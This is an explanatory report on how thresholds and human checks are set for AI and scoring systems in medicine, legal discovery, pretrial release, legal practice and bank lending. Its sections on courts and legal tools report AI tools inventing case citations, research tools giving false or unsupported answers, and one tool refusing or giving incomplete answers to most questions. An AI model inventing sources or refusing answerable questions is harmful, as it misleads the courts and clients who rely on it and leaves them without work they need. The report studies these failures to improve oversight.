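The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a product before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. The maker would repeat the tests periodically, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and look for changes in performance. Repeating the tests matters because the underlying model's developer may update it even when the product's maker has changed nothing. A change control plan could cover some of these updates.

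Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA applications, strongly supports the exchange. It argues that a study before approval covers only one version of a product and one group of patients, and may cost more than a small company can afford. Its clients would benefit from lower costs before approval, but the argument has some merit for text messages. A clinician can reread a message that the software cleared and judge immediately whether it described an emergency. In the Medicaid data, about 4% of the messages cleared by the word-based system described emergencies, so a clinician who reread 100 of them would expect to find about four. Breast screening programmes have to wait years for similar information. However, patients would be exposed to the product's mistakes while the maker was still discovering them.

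The FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and developers of language models, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing products on them. It worries that a small difference in how the FDA classifies a product could greatly change what its maker has to do. It agrees that the FDA should consider both missed emergencies and needless referrals.

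The Chamber objects to treating products for patients as riskier by default. It argues that helping a patient prepare for an appointment is much less risky than recommending an immediate change of medication. It also wants the FDA to test specific tasks instead of a product's general "competency", a word that might suggest the software has a doctor's broad abilities.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors want the FDA to hold developers accountable for the safety and performance of these products. The groups argue that developers are best placed to evaluate them. This position is reasonable when the developer controls the model, the prompt and the rules. It is weaker when a hospital has rewritten the prompt, since a few words may change how often the product defers.

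Binding rules are probably a long way off. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance years later. Until binding rules exist, the agency's policy may emerge from its decisions about individual products.

### UpDoc's fixed protocol

The FDA cleared UpDoc's product on 23 December 2025. According to Innolitics, a language model holds the conversation, and a fixed protocol within the product determines the medical response. A clinician supervises its use.

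In a hypothetical protocol for a blood sugar medicine, for example, the model asks the patient for the week's readings and enters them in a form. The protocol then keeps the dose the same if the readings are in the target range, changes it by a set amount if they are slightly high, and calls a clinician if any reading is dangerously low. The people who write the protocol choose these limits. A regulator can inspect them, and they stay the same however a question to the model is worded.

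This restores a threshold that somebody can find and change, but the protocol can act only on what the model passes to it. If a patient mentions feeling faint and the model doesn't record it, even perfect limits won't help. The maker would still need to test how often the model misses or misrecords important information.

UpDoc's clearance is evidence that the FDA will accept a language model in a narrow, supervised role. It is much weaker evidence that the agency would accept a model that makes the medical decision itself. MedTech Dive has reported that no medical device on the market uses generative AI "in a regulated way", which the clearance seems to contradict unless UpDoc's product was not yet on sale.

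### Utah's agreements with Nolla and Doctronic

Utah has allowed AI to go further than this, through agreements with individual companies. In October 2026, a pilot began in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. In an agreement of this kind, physicians' checks can loosen in stages, for example:

| Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
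| Up to the 500th | Review the AI's decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | Check a weekly sample |

The thresholds in this example are numbers of patients. In the first stage, a physician checks all of the AI's work, regardless of its confidence. This avoids the problem of unreliable confidence scores, at least until the AI starts prescribing alone.

A hundred patients is a small test, because even if physicians found nothing wrong with the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of bad prescriptions could still be as high as 3%, with 95% confidence. After 500 without a fault, the upper limit would be 0.6%. An agreement of this kind also needs a limit on errors. Otherwise, the checks could be loosened after the 100th patient even if physicians had rejected ten prescriptions.

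The weekly sample would detect problems slowly. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong and physicians checked 20 a week, they would have an 18% chance of seeing a bad one in any week. That may be acceptable for acne, because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm from a wrong prescription without relying on the model's judgment. The list gives less protection to a patient whose "acne" is really another condition, so the AI also has to recognise when to refer someone to a doctor.

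Utah had already allowed an AI system from Doctronic to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. A renewal is easier than a first prescription in one respect, because a doctor has already chosen the drug. But the patient may have developed a side effect or started another medicine since then, and many of these drugs can do more harm than an acne cream. The number of medications on the list is therefore a poor measure of the risk. For each medication, somebody has to decide which answers from a patient should stop the renewal and bring in a doctor.

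## Who sets the cut-off when software sorts documents for a lawsuit?

In American lawsuits, lawyers choose a new cut-off for each case, test it on that case's documents, and may have to defend it to an opponent who wanted a different one. Hospitals, by contrast, often get a threshold that the software's maker chose using data from other hospitals' patients.

The cut-off matters in *discovery*, the stage before trial when each side must give the other the relevant documents it asks for, except confidential legal advice and similar material. A large company may have millions of emails to search. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, cites a Kansas case in which dealing with 322,524 documents cost $791,700, or about $2.45 each. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells document-review software. *Technology-assisted review*, or TAR, cuts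 the cost by using software to predict which documents are relevant. Lawyers usually read the documents above the cut-off, and nobody reads the rest.

### From training to the discard pile

The company first narrows the collection to certain employees and dates, and often to documents that contain agreed keywords. Lawyers label a batch of the remaining documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software learns which language goes with each label.

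In the older form of TAR, the lawyers also label a separate *control set* that the software doesn't learn from. They compare the software's predictions for this set with their own labels, add more training documents and repeat until further training makes little difference. The software then scores the whole collection, and the lawyers choose a cut-off.

In the newer form, the software keeps training and re-ranking the unread documents, typically on a scale of 1 to 100, while the lawyers work through them from the top. The lawyers stop when relevant documents become rare, and that stopping point serves as the threshold. The point is hard to set in advance. Judge Andrew Peck, who in 2012 was the first judge to approve this kind of software, wrote that courts probably could not approve a stopping point before the parties had trained the software and checked its results.

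Finally, a lawyer reads a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones the review has missed. Lawyers' impressions are a poor substitute for this check. In a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron, which Ahmadia and colleagues describe, experienced legal staff searching by keyword believed they were finding at least 75% of the relevant documents when they were finding about 20%.

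### What the sample can show

Suppose the lawyers have found 8,000 relevant documents and left 80,000 unread. They read a random 1,500 of the 80,000 and find 15 relevant ones, which is 1%. Lawyers call this the *elusion rate*, and it is the same thing as the accepted-case error rate. One percent of 80,000 is 800, so the estimated *recall*, the share of all relevant documents that the review found, is

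8,000 / (8,000 + 800) = 91%

The 95% confidence interval for 15 out of 1,500 is about 0.56% to 1.65%. The review could therefore have missed from about 450 to 1,320 documents, which puts recall between 86% and 95%.

A low elusion rate doesn't guarantee good recall, just as a low error rate is weak evidence that a test detects a rare disease. With an elusion rate of 3%, the lawyers in the example would have missed 2,400 relevant documents, and recall would be 77%. If they had found only 800 relevant documents, the same elusion rate would mean a recall of 25%.

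The size of the sample also leaves room for argument. Lawyers often ask for a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. The protocol attached to Peck's opinion in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A.* (2015) gives a standard formula for the number of documents this takes:

n = 1.96² × N × P × (1 − P) / [E² × (N − 1) + 1.96² × P × (1 − P)]

N is the number of documents in the pile, E is the margin of error, and P is the share that the lawyers expect to be relevant. If they have no idea, they can set P at 0.5. With a margin of two points and a pile of 80,000, they would then have to read 2,331 documents. If they expect 1% to be relevant, they would have to read only 95. Finding one relevant document among those 95 would be consistent with a recall anywhere from about 64% to almost 100%. A two-point margin is far too wide when the rate itself is about 1%, so an agreement should state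 the number of documents as well as the margin.

According to the law firm Sidley, the two sides in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024) disagreed about whether to measure recall or elusion, and how precisely. The plaintiffs wanted 98% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points, while OpenAI proposed 95% and five points. For a large collection and an assumed proportion of 0.5, the plaintiffs' terms would require a sample of about 3,400 documents, and OpenAI's about 385.

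### Who chooses the cut-off

By default, the party that hands over the documents (the producing party) chooses how to find them. In *Hyles v. City of New York* (2016), a city employee who was suing over her demotion wanted the city to use technology-assisted review (TAR), and the city preferred keyword searches. Judge Peck agreed with her that TAR was generally cheaper and better, but refused to impose it. The city's search had to be "reasonable and proportional", not perfect. If she later showed that the documents the city handed over were incomplete, the city might have to search again.

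Peck relied on Principle 6 of the Sedona Principles, influential guidelines from a legal research institute called the Sedona Conference. Under that principle, the producing party is "best situated" to evaluate methods for producing its own electronic documents. A company knows its own files best, but it also has an interest in not finding the embarrassing ones, and the principle doesn't remove that conflict of interest.

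The parties can agree to share more control. In *Rio Tinto*, a dispute between two mining companies, each side promised to show the other its non-privileged training documents, including the irrelevant ones. Each would also sample its discard pile, hand over any relevant documents it found and report the implied recall. Human reviewers would check all the documents that the software couldn't assess. The agreement set no minimum recall, and Rio Tinto's lawyers planned to keep training until they were satisfied with the results. Each side therefore still chose its own cut-off, but knew that the other would see the consequences.

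A court can also order a test of the review, as Gilbert (2018) did in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a price-fixing case against chicken producers. A lawyer who knows the case reads 3,000 documents without being told how they were classified. If the party used technology-assisted review (TAR), 500 of the documents come from those the review marked relevant, 500 from those human reviewers rejected, and 2,000 from those nobody read.

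This test counts the reviewers' mistakes as well as the software's. Suppose that in the example people read 20,000 documents, marking 8,000 relevant and 12,000 irrelevant, and that the expert finds the following:

| Group | Documents | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 8,000 | 450 of 500 | 7,200 |
| Rejected by a reviewer | 12,000 | 20 of 500 | 480 |
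| Never read | 80,000 | 20 of 2,000 | 800 |

Recall is now 7,200 out of 8,480, or 85%, although the elusion rate of the unread pile is still 1%.

The opponent receives the results for all 3,000 documents, the recall estimate, and copies of the relevant documents that the review missed, except privileged ones. If the sides can't agree that the review is complete, a court-appointed expert called a *special master* decides whether it must continue. Either side can ask the judge to review that decision. The same test applies to a party that uses only human reviewers, with 2,500 documents from the rejected pile. That follows Peck's view in *Rio Tinto* that courts shouldn't hold TAR to a higher standard than keywords or manual review.

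The chicken producers' test measures recall only among the documents left after any keyword search. If keywords had already removed 30% of the relevant documents, a review that found 91% of the rest would have an overall recall of only 64%. Ahmadia and colleagues report that the parties in *In re Insulin Pricing Litigation* (2025) agreed that there should be a test but disagreed about which documents it should cover.

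### Why there is no standard recall target

Gilbert's order in the chicken case comes closest to setting an official number. Under the order, a recall of about 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but a review can pass with less or fail with more. Much depends on which documents the review missed. Eight hundred copies of a newsletter that the opponent already has hardly matter, but one email about fixing prices could decide the case.

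Other judges have avoided giving a number. In 2024, the court handling passenger sexual assault claims against Uber required disclosure of recall but set no minimum. Ahmadia and colleagues call it a misconception that a review is complete once it reaches a fixed level of recall, such as 75% or 80%.

They base this partly on *proportionality*, a limit in the federal rules on how much effort a party must make. Judges weigh the burden of a search against its likely benefit, considering the money at stake, the importance of the issues and each side's resources. At $2.45 a document, reading the 80,000 discarded documents would cost about $196,000, or $245 for each of the 800 relevant ones. That could be worthwhile in an antitrust case over billions of dollars, but probably not in a dispute over one person's demotion.

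Lawyers could also read only part of the discard pile. If its 10,000 highest-ranked documents contained half of the 800 missing relevant ones, reading them would cost about $25,000 and raise recall from 91% to 95%. A universal target would prevent lawyers from weighing that cost against the gain in recall, and it could encourage them to stop at 80% even when the next few hundred relevant documents were cheap to find.

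But a party can't know in advance whether 72% will be enough, so Ahmadia and colleagues advise lawyers to write down their measures and, where appropriate, their stopping criteria before the review starts.

### When a language model does the sorting

Lawyers can use a language model to sort documents without labelling thousands of examples. They write a prompt that describes what is relevant, compare the model's answers with their own on a control set, and revise the prompt until the two mostly agree. The wording of the prompt therefore largely determines which documents count as relevant, much as a cut-off would. Because the lawyers have fitted the prompt to the control set, they need a fresh sample to test the final result.

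Sampling the discard pile works as well for a language model as for any other method, because it only requires somebody to read some of the rejected documents. Early evidence on how well the models perform is encouraging but limited. Ahmadia and colleagues quote a 2025 magazine article in which Lea Malani Bays reports that early studies suggest generative AI can find more than 95% of relevant documents. A judge can't determine from results on other document collections what the model missed in the current case.

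Before 2026, courts had barely considered who sets the cut-off. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* lists questions that were still open, including whether a model could make the final decision on relevance and how to measure its errors. Three court orders from July 2026 give partial answers.

In *James v. Cerebras Systems*, the parties agreed to a test, which the judge approved. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that each side must disclose its model and all its prompts, and send the other any changed prompt within three business days. Each side must also sample the documents its model rejects, with 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points. The parties expect no more than 3% of the rejected documents to be relevant (the elusion rate). That limit may be strict or very loose,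 depending on how many relevant documents the collection contains.

The *ESI Protocol Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, issued in a case about payments for medical care, applies one procedure to what it calls "TAR/AI". The parties must submit a joint protocol within 50 days of their first formal responses to document requests. If they can't agree, each side sends the judge a letter of up to ten pages. The procedure doesn't prescribe a recall level, but it forces the parties to raise any dispute early.

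The court in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* went furthest in accepting the technology and gave the opponent the least information. Subscribers had accused LinkedIn of monopolising its market, and LinkedIn planned to sort its documents with Relativity aiR, a language-model product. According to Minerva26's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026), the software would make the final decisions on relevance, and people would check only samples. In ordinary TAR, lawyers review the documents above the cut-off, but here the software would decide on documents both above and below it.

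The subscribers asked for the elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of people checking the software, but Judge Laurel Beeler refused. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes her two reasons. First, the parties' existing agreement required LinkedIn to disclose only that it was using TAR, and she counted aiR as a form of TAR. Second, the subscribers hadn't identified a specific fault in LinkedIn's production. They had pointed only to the number of documents going into the software, 204,444, which she didn't consider evidence of a fault on its own.

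She also let LinkedIn use 25 keyword searches to decide which documents the software would see. The subscribers objected that the software could assess the whole collection and that the keywords would needlessly remove relevant documents, according to HaystackID's *“Search, Forward” with AI*. But they hadn't shown that any of the searches was too narrow, and the files of just two of the 19 employees involved came to about 800 gigabytes. Beeler told the two sides to discuss the searches and allowed the subscribers to raise specific complaints later.

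Minerva26 sees a conflict between *Schulte*, which treats language models as ordinary technology-assisted review (TAR), and *Cerebras*, which gives them their own rules. The two conflict less than they seem to, because the *Cerebras* judge was approving what the parties had already negotiated. *Schulte* is also one magistrate judge's order and, as ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* notes, doesn't bind other courts.

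### May the opponent see the threshold and the sample?

Judges have given different answers, and prior agreements explain some of the difference.

| Case | Source of the rules | Minimum result | What the opponent can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rio Tinto* (2015) | Agreement | None | Training documents, discard-pile results and implied recall |
| *Broiler Chicken* (2018) | Court order | None, with 70% to 80% recall as a guide | Results for 3,000 documents, and the relevant ones missed |
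| *Cerebras* (2026) | Agreement | Elusion expected to stay at or below 3% | Prompts, testing method and results |
| *Schulte* (2026) | Earlier agreement on TAR, applied by the judge | None | The keyword searches and basic facts about the software's use |

Producing parties object to "discovery on discovery", an investigation into how a party searched for documents rather than into the facts of the case. It costs money, and the parties can argue over every figure disclosed. Irrelevant documents may contain trade secrets or personal information that the opponent has no right to see. Prompts and training choices may reveal how lawyers think about the case, which American law often protects. For this reason, eDiscovery Today was surprised that the *Cerebras* parties disclosed their prompts. Producing parties can also fairly point out that nobody used to ask for an error rate when junior lawyers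 reviewed the documents.

The requesting party needs evidence of a specific fault before it can see the figures most likely to reveal one. It might notice that an email it already has from another source is missing, but it can't notice the absence of documents it has never heard of. The producing party may also make honest mistakes. In *Bridgestone v. IBM*, which Peck discusses in *Rio Tinto*, the parties told the judge in 2015 that some training documents labelled irrelevant were relevant. Software trained on such labels could discard similar documents.

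People can also disagree about what is relevant. A court gave this reason in 2025 when it let Uber see samples of the plaintiffs' social media activity, including posts the plaintiffs had classed as irrelevant, according to JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*. Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* describes another case in which the judge ordered a company to hand over a random sample of the training documents its reviewers had labelled irrelevant.

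A possible compromise is to disclose the result but not the documents. In a copyright case that artists brought against Stability AI and other companies, *Order on ESI Protocol; Protective Order; Deposition Protocol* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, lets each party check its own review. After receiving the produced documents, the opponent can ask about the method, and the party that produced them must disclose the "end-to-end" recall. But a recall figure depends on who judged the sample. If the opponent would have counted 45 of the 1,500 discarded documents as relevant instead of 15, the estimate in the example would fall from 91% to 77%.

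The cut-off score alone would be little use to an opponent, just as it is little use to a hospital. The recall estimate, the size of the sample and the relevant documents found in it are much more informative. They also cost little to provide, since reading 1,500 documents at $2.45 each costs about $3,700 and a careful producing party will read them anyway. DLA Piper (2026) considers recall and elusion important parts of a defensible review even where the opponent can't demand to see them. On these grounds, the case for disclosing these results seems stronger than the case for disclosing prompts or large numbers of irrelevant documents. After *Schulte*, though, a party that wants the results would be wise to negotiate for them before the review begins.

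## Who decides when courts and lawyers must check AI output?

Rules for courts and lawyers usually make a named person responsible for checking everything that software produces, so nobody has to choose a score at which that person takes over. This works only if people do the checking. More than 2,000 times, courts around the world have caught parties relying on material AI invented, usually citations of cases that don't exist.

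### Pretrial risk scores

Soon after an arrest, an American judge has to decide whether to release the accused before trial, and on what conditions. Many courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring system simple enough to work out by hand. It adds up points for nine facts, including the person's age, earlier convictions and missed court dates. It then gives a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a flag if the risk of violence is high.

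The PSA's developers publish the points, but each jurisdiction decides what the scores lead to. A local team draws up a Release Conditions Matrix, a grid with one score along each side and a release level in each of its 36 boxes. For example, people who score 2 on both scales might get only court date reminders, while people who score 4 on both might also have to check in with staff every month. The boundaries between levels are thresholds, and Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* recommends that judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and staff who work with victims help set them.

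A new team doesn't know what the scores mean locally. Where the developers tested the PSA, people who scored 1 on either scale had a success rate of about 90%, but the rate could differ elsewhere. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) notes that researchers urge local validation before a court starts using such a tool. A county can do this with records of past arrests. The guide also advises teams to revise the grid if their resources change, so the number of monitoring staff can change a threshold, as testing capacity did in Akita.

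Someone with no criminal record who is charged with a very serious violent crime can get a very low risk score, so many teams add a rule that moves such people to a stricter level. In 29 Indiana counties, the grids gave the charge more weight than the risk score, according to *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices*. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Promoting Success* states that the PSA grid should never include detention, because state and federal law determine who is eligible for it. The judge may also depart from the grid.

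### How often judges depart from recommendations

In one large county in the southeastern United States, judges departed from the recommendation almost half the time. *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) covers 8,486 people booked into the county's jail in 2017 and 2018. Pretrial staff could recommend detention even though the matrix could not, and they did so for 78% of people, while judges detained 39%.

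| Score for a new arrest | Staff recommended detention | Judge detained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 14% |
| 2 | 61% | 20% |
| 3 | 83% | 35% |
| 4 | 92% | 52% |
| 5 | 95% | 65% |
| 6 | 92% | 71% |

Staff recommended detention for more than half of the people with the lowest score. Judges followed the scores more closely, detaining people with a score of 6 at five times the rate of people with a score of 1. So a judge who rejected a recommendation was not necessarily ignoring the PSA.

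Judges departed from staff advice by releasing 3,635 people whom staff wanted to detain and detaining 352 whom staff wanted to release. Bechtel and colleagues looked at 1,575 released people whose cases had finished. Of those released against staff advice, 17% had a new arrest while awaiting trial, compared with 7% of those released in line with it. Some gap is to be expected if staff recommended detention for riskier people. After adjustment for risk scores, age, sex and race, departures had no significant link with new arrests or missed court dates.

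These figures can't show whether the judges were right, because nobody knows what the detained people would have done if released, and half of all the cases were still open. But about five in six of the people released against the staff's advice had no new arrest, and following that advice would have meant jailing them along with those who were arrested again.

Judges elsewhere have been stricter than the recommendations. Bechtel and colleagues cite a study of a Virginia risk tool in a southeastern district, where judges followed the recommendation in fewer than half of cases and often imposed harsher conditions. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai and colleagues (2023) provided the PSA results in some cases and withheld them in others. Providing them made little difference overall to the court's decisions or to the behaviour of the accused. A local team's grid can therefore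 have little influence over who is released.

### What professional rules require

Lawyers who use software to sort documents can at least estimate how many relevant ones they have missed. A chatbot's legal advice usually comes without a score, and professional rules don't set one. In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA) told lawyers never to rely on AI output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review", as LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024) reports.

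How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. In one of the ABA's examples, a lawyer uses AI to summarise many long contracts. The lawyer may not have to read them all if an earlier comparison on a smaller set showed that the tool's summaries were accurate. This is a form of local validation, but the ABA didn't say how large the smaller set should be. A lawyer who found no errors in 60 summaries could be 95% confident only that fewer than 5% of the tool's summaries contain errors.

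The ABA also accepts that good past experience with a tool can justify less checking. An article in the National Law Review objects that suppliers constantly change their models, so last week's experience may not apply today. A software update similarly disrupted the mammography threshold in Grampian. The objection seems right unless the lawyer repeats the comparison after each update.

In England and Wales, the rules are stricter for citations than for other work. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and their firms, published a warning notice, *Misuse of AI*, in August 2026. The SRA expects solicitors to be sure that every case they cite in court is genuine, relevant and supports the argument. Relying on an AI tool is no defence. In *Ayinde*, a 2025 case, the High Court referred a solicitor and a barrister to their regulators over false citations. For AI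 in general, the SRA asks for a "proportionate, risk-based approach", so each firm decides how much to check.

The SRA gives more detail about checking the work of staff. *Effective supervision* advises that a supervisor may need some awareness of every file in high-risk work, while a small sample may be enough for standardised, low-risk work. The sample should include work that the employee did not ask the supervisor to check. That would be a good rule for AI too, because a lawyer who reads only the answers that a system marks as doubtful will miss mistakes in the rest. Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* reports that firms may also use AI to help supervise, as long as an authorised person remains accountable.

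The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) requires English judges to check any information from an AI tool before using it. Judges may use AI to summarise a long document, but they must always read the underlying documents themselves.

Courts disagree about whether lawyers should also have to disclose that they used AI. The table draws on *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), a consultation paper from the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales.

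| Court or body | What lawyers must disclose | What they must confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Federal court, Northern District of Texas | Use of generative AI, on the first page of a brief | No separate statement in the disclosure rule |
| Judge Arteaga, Eastern District of Pennsylvania | The tool, how they used it and which passages it produced | That they have verified every citation |
| Supreme Court of New South Wales | That AI did not generate the content of an affidavit or witness statement | That citations in AI-assisted submissions exist, and are accurate and relevant |
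| Singapore courts | Nothing in advance | Compliance with the court's guidance, if asked |
| Civil Justice Council (proposal) | Use of AI to generate evidence | Nothing new for a statement of case that names the responsible lawyer |

The Council argues that a named lawyer's responsibility is enough for a statement of case, the document in which each side sets out its claim or defence. Software suppliers are building AI into so many legal tools that lawyers may soon struggle to say whether they used it, so a general disclosure might appear on nearly every document and be of little use to the judge. A certificate that someone has verified each citation is more useful, because it names a task and makes it harder to claim later that nobody thought to do it. In mid-November 2026, the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI in preparing court documents* page still listed only the interim report.

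### The count of invented citations

Counts of invented citations usually come from Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. One of its earliest entries is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from June 2023 in which a lawyer relied on cases that ChatGPT had made up.

| Date | Cases in the database | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 712 | Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) |
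| April 2026 | More than 1,300 | heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184, of which 1,492 in the United States | Vaquill (2026), a legal AI company |

The total tripled in less than ten months. Some of the growth may come from better reporting, and many more people now use AI. The database also includes people who represented themselves. They have no professional duty to check and often no means of doing so. The database can't show what share of lawyers skip their checks, because nobody counts the filings without invented cases or the invented cases that went unnoticed.

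Large firms have also failed to catch AI errors. *'Shocked it has taken them so long'* (Cox, 2026) names Pinsent Masons and Sullivan & Cromwell among the firms with AI-related mistakes. Pinsent Masons then used AI to write a letter explaining its false references, and the letter was wrong too, according to *What are the risks of using AI for law firms* (Chambers and Partners). *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* (Rose, 2026) reports that a disciplinary tribunal struck off a foreign lawyer registered in England who had used misleading AI-generated quotes and citations to defend himself before it. The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the New Law Journal.

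### Legal research tools

Lawyers can buy research tools that search a legal database before answering, which should make invented cases less likely. An early test, reported in *Hallucination-Free?* (Varun Magesh and colleagues, 2025) and cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that 17% to 33% of these tools' answers still contained false statements or cited sources that didn't support what they said.

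The products differed in how often they gave a usable answer. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and was wrong on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and wrong on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI was also wrong on 17%, but it refused to answer or gave an incomplete answer more than 60% of the time.

Lexis+ AI was wrong on about 21% of the questions it answered fully, and Ask Practical Law AI on more than 40%. Their error rates look about equal when measured across all questions, because Ask Practical Law AI declined to answer more often. Declining more often did not make its remaining answers more reliable. It searched only its own collection of practice guides, which probably explains many of the refusals. A law firm choosing a tool should therefore ask what share of questions it answers and how often those answers are wrong.

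Magesh and colleagues tested 2024 versions, and both suppliers have since changed their products, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's tools. The difference between refusing often and refusing at the right moments still matters for newer tools.

### Garfield.Law and LawFairy

Some newer legal services set limits in advance on what their software may do. Garfield.Law, which the SRA authorised in 2025, helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court in England and Wales. It charges £2 for a polite reminder and £7.50 for a formal letter before a claim, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. It can also draft court documents and prepare the client for trial.

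The SRA approved the firm after checking where people would take over. The software can't propose case law, so it is unlikely to cite invented cases. It needs the client's approval before each step. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the software produces, and the firm had to supervise claims more closely at launch.

The client's approval checks the facts, since the client knows whether the invoice was paid. Few clients could tell whether a court document is legally sound, so lawyers have to check that. Garfield's co-founder, Philip Young, said at the launch that he was watching all the documents and would later move to "risk-based sampling". Thomas (2026) reports in *Future of law* that a lawyer was still checking every document that a language model had helped to create in April 2026. Sampling would require someone to decide how many documents to read and how many faults to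 tolerate, which full checking avoids.

Young told Thomas that the firm's lawyers rarely need to change anything, and that their review may soon do more harm than good. He could be right, since a lawyer can introduce errors into a correct document. But the lawyers may also be making few changes because they have stopped reading carefully. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) reports that Garfield won a court case in June 2026, though one win is little evidence of how often its documents contain mistakes.

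LawFairy, an immigration law firm that the SRA authorised in February 2026, uses the type of legal question to decide whether software or a person handles a case. Its software applies fixed rules where eligibility depends on objective criteria, and a person takes cases that depend on someone's credibility or right to family life. Rose (2026) reports in *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* that the firm's first completed consumer case was a UK visa for a Swiss national.

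A line of this kind is easier to inspect than a confidence score. The lawyer Sönke Lund told Thomas that its weak point is a case that looks routine but falls under an exception missing from the software's rules. The software would not flag such a case, so LawFairy would need a person to read some of the cases the software treats as routine.

### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which runs private alternatives to court, has offered an AI arbitrator since November 2025. According to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the AI arbitrator is available only for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents, without witnesses. Both parties must agree to use it.

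The software summarises each side's case, and the parties confirm that the summaries are accurate. It then analyses the evidence and drafts a decision. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the final award. The AI may not decide a case by itself, however high its confidence. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* describes the process as "a supervised workflow" in which the human arbitrator is responsible for the result.

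The parties never see the AI's draft, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. They can correct a misunderstood claim, but they can't tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the reasoning or signed it unchanged. The AAA reports that early tests cut costs by at least 35%. Much of that saving presumably comes from arbitrators spending less time on each case, which is in some tension with thorough review. The AAA could ease this concern by publishing how often arbitrators change the AI's proposed outcome.

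### Does "check everything" work?

For citations, checking everything is clearly the right rule. Suppose a tool invents 1% of its citations and a lawyer files a document with 20 of them. The chance that at least one is invented is 18%, and checking only half would still leave a 10% chance of missing one. If looking up a case takes two minutes and an invented one leads to 50 hours of extra hearings and explanations, then under Chow's rule a citation should be checked whenever the chance that it is invented is above one in 1,500. No research tool that Magesh and colleagues tested had a rate close to that low.

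Reading 10,000 contracts to check 10,000 summaries would remove the reason for using AI, so lawyers will check only a sample whether or not the rules allow it. The ABA's approach of testing a tool first and then relying on it is more realistic for such bulk work, as long as somebody states the sample size and the acceptable error rate.

Checking everything also gets harder as the software improves. A lawyer who finds a mistake in every fifth answer has good reason to keep looking. If mistakes fall to one in 500 answers, the lawyer may read for weeks without finding any and will probably start to skim. The pretrial judges don't seem to have had this problem, perhaps because they often disagreed with the recommendations and had other information about each case. Someone reviewing a well-written legal document has no such reason to disagree.

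The court cases show that some lawyers don't check AI output, but a firm also needs to know how often its own reviewers miss errors. It could measure this by planting some. If it added 50 faulty documents to a lawyer's normal queue over a year and the lawyer caught 40, the firm would know that about one in five was getting through. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. The firm would have to remove the planted errors before anything went to a client or a court, but it could then compare its reviewers' miss rate with the software's error rate.

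## How do banks set and test thresholds?

Banks use separate thresholds to decide which loan applications need an employee's judgment and which transactions to investigate for money laundering. Unlike most hospitals, a bank usually sets them itself, because it has years of records on its own customers.

### Accept, refer or decline

Lenders commonly sort applicants into three bands by the estimated probability that they will default. Applications in the middle band go to an *underwriter*, an employee who assesses loans.

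Suppose a bank earns $500 from each borrower who repays and loses $5,000 on each who defaults. An underwriter's review costs $50. The underwriters turn down half of the applicants who would default, but also a tenth of those who would repay. If p is the probability of default, the bank's average profit per application is:

- Accept: 500 × (1 − p) − 5,000 × p
- Refer: 450 × (1 − p) − 2,500 × p − 50
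- Decline: 0

Referring is most profitable when p is between about 4% and 14%. The bank should accept applicants below that band and decline those above it. Without underwriters, it would have a single threshold at about 9%.

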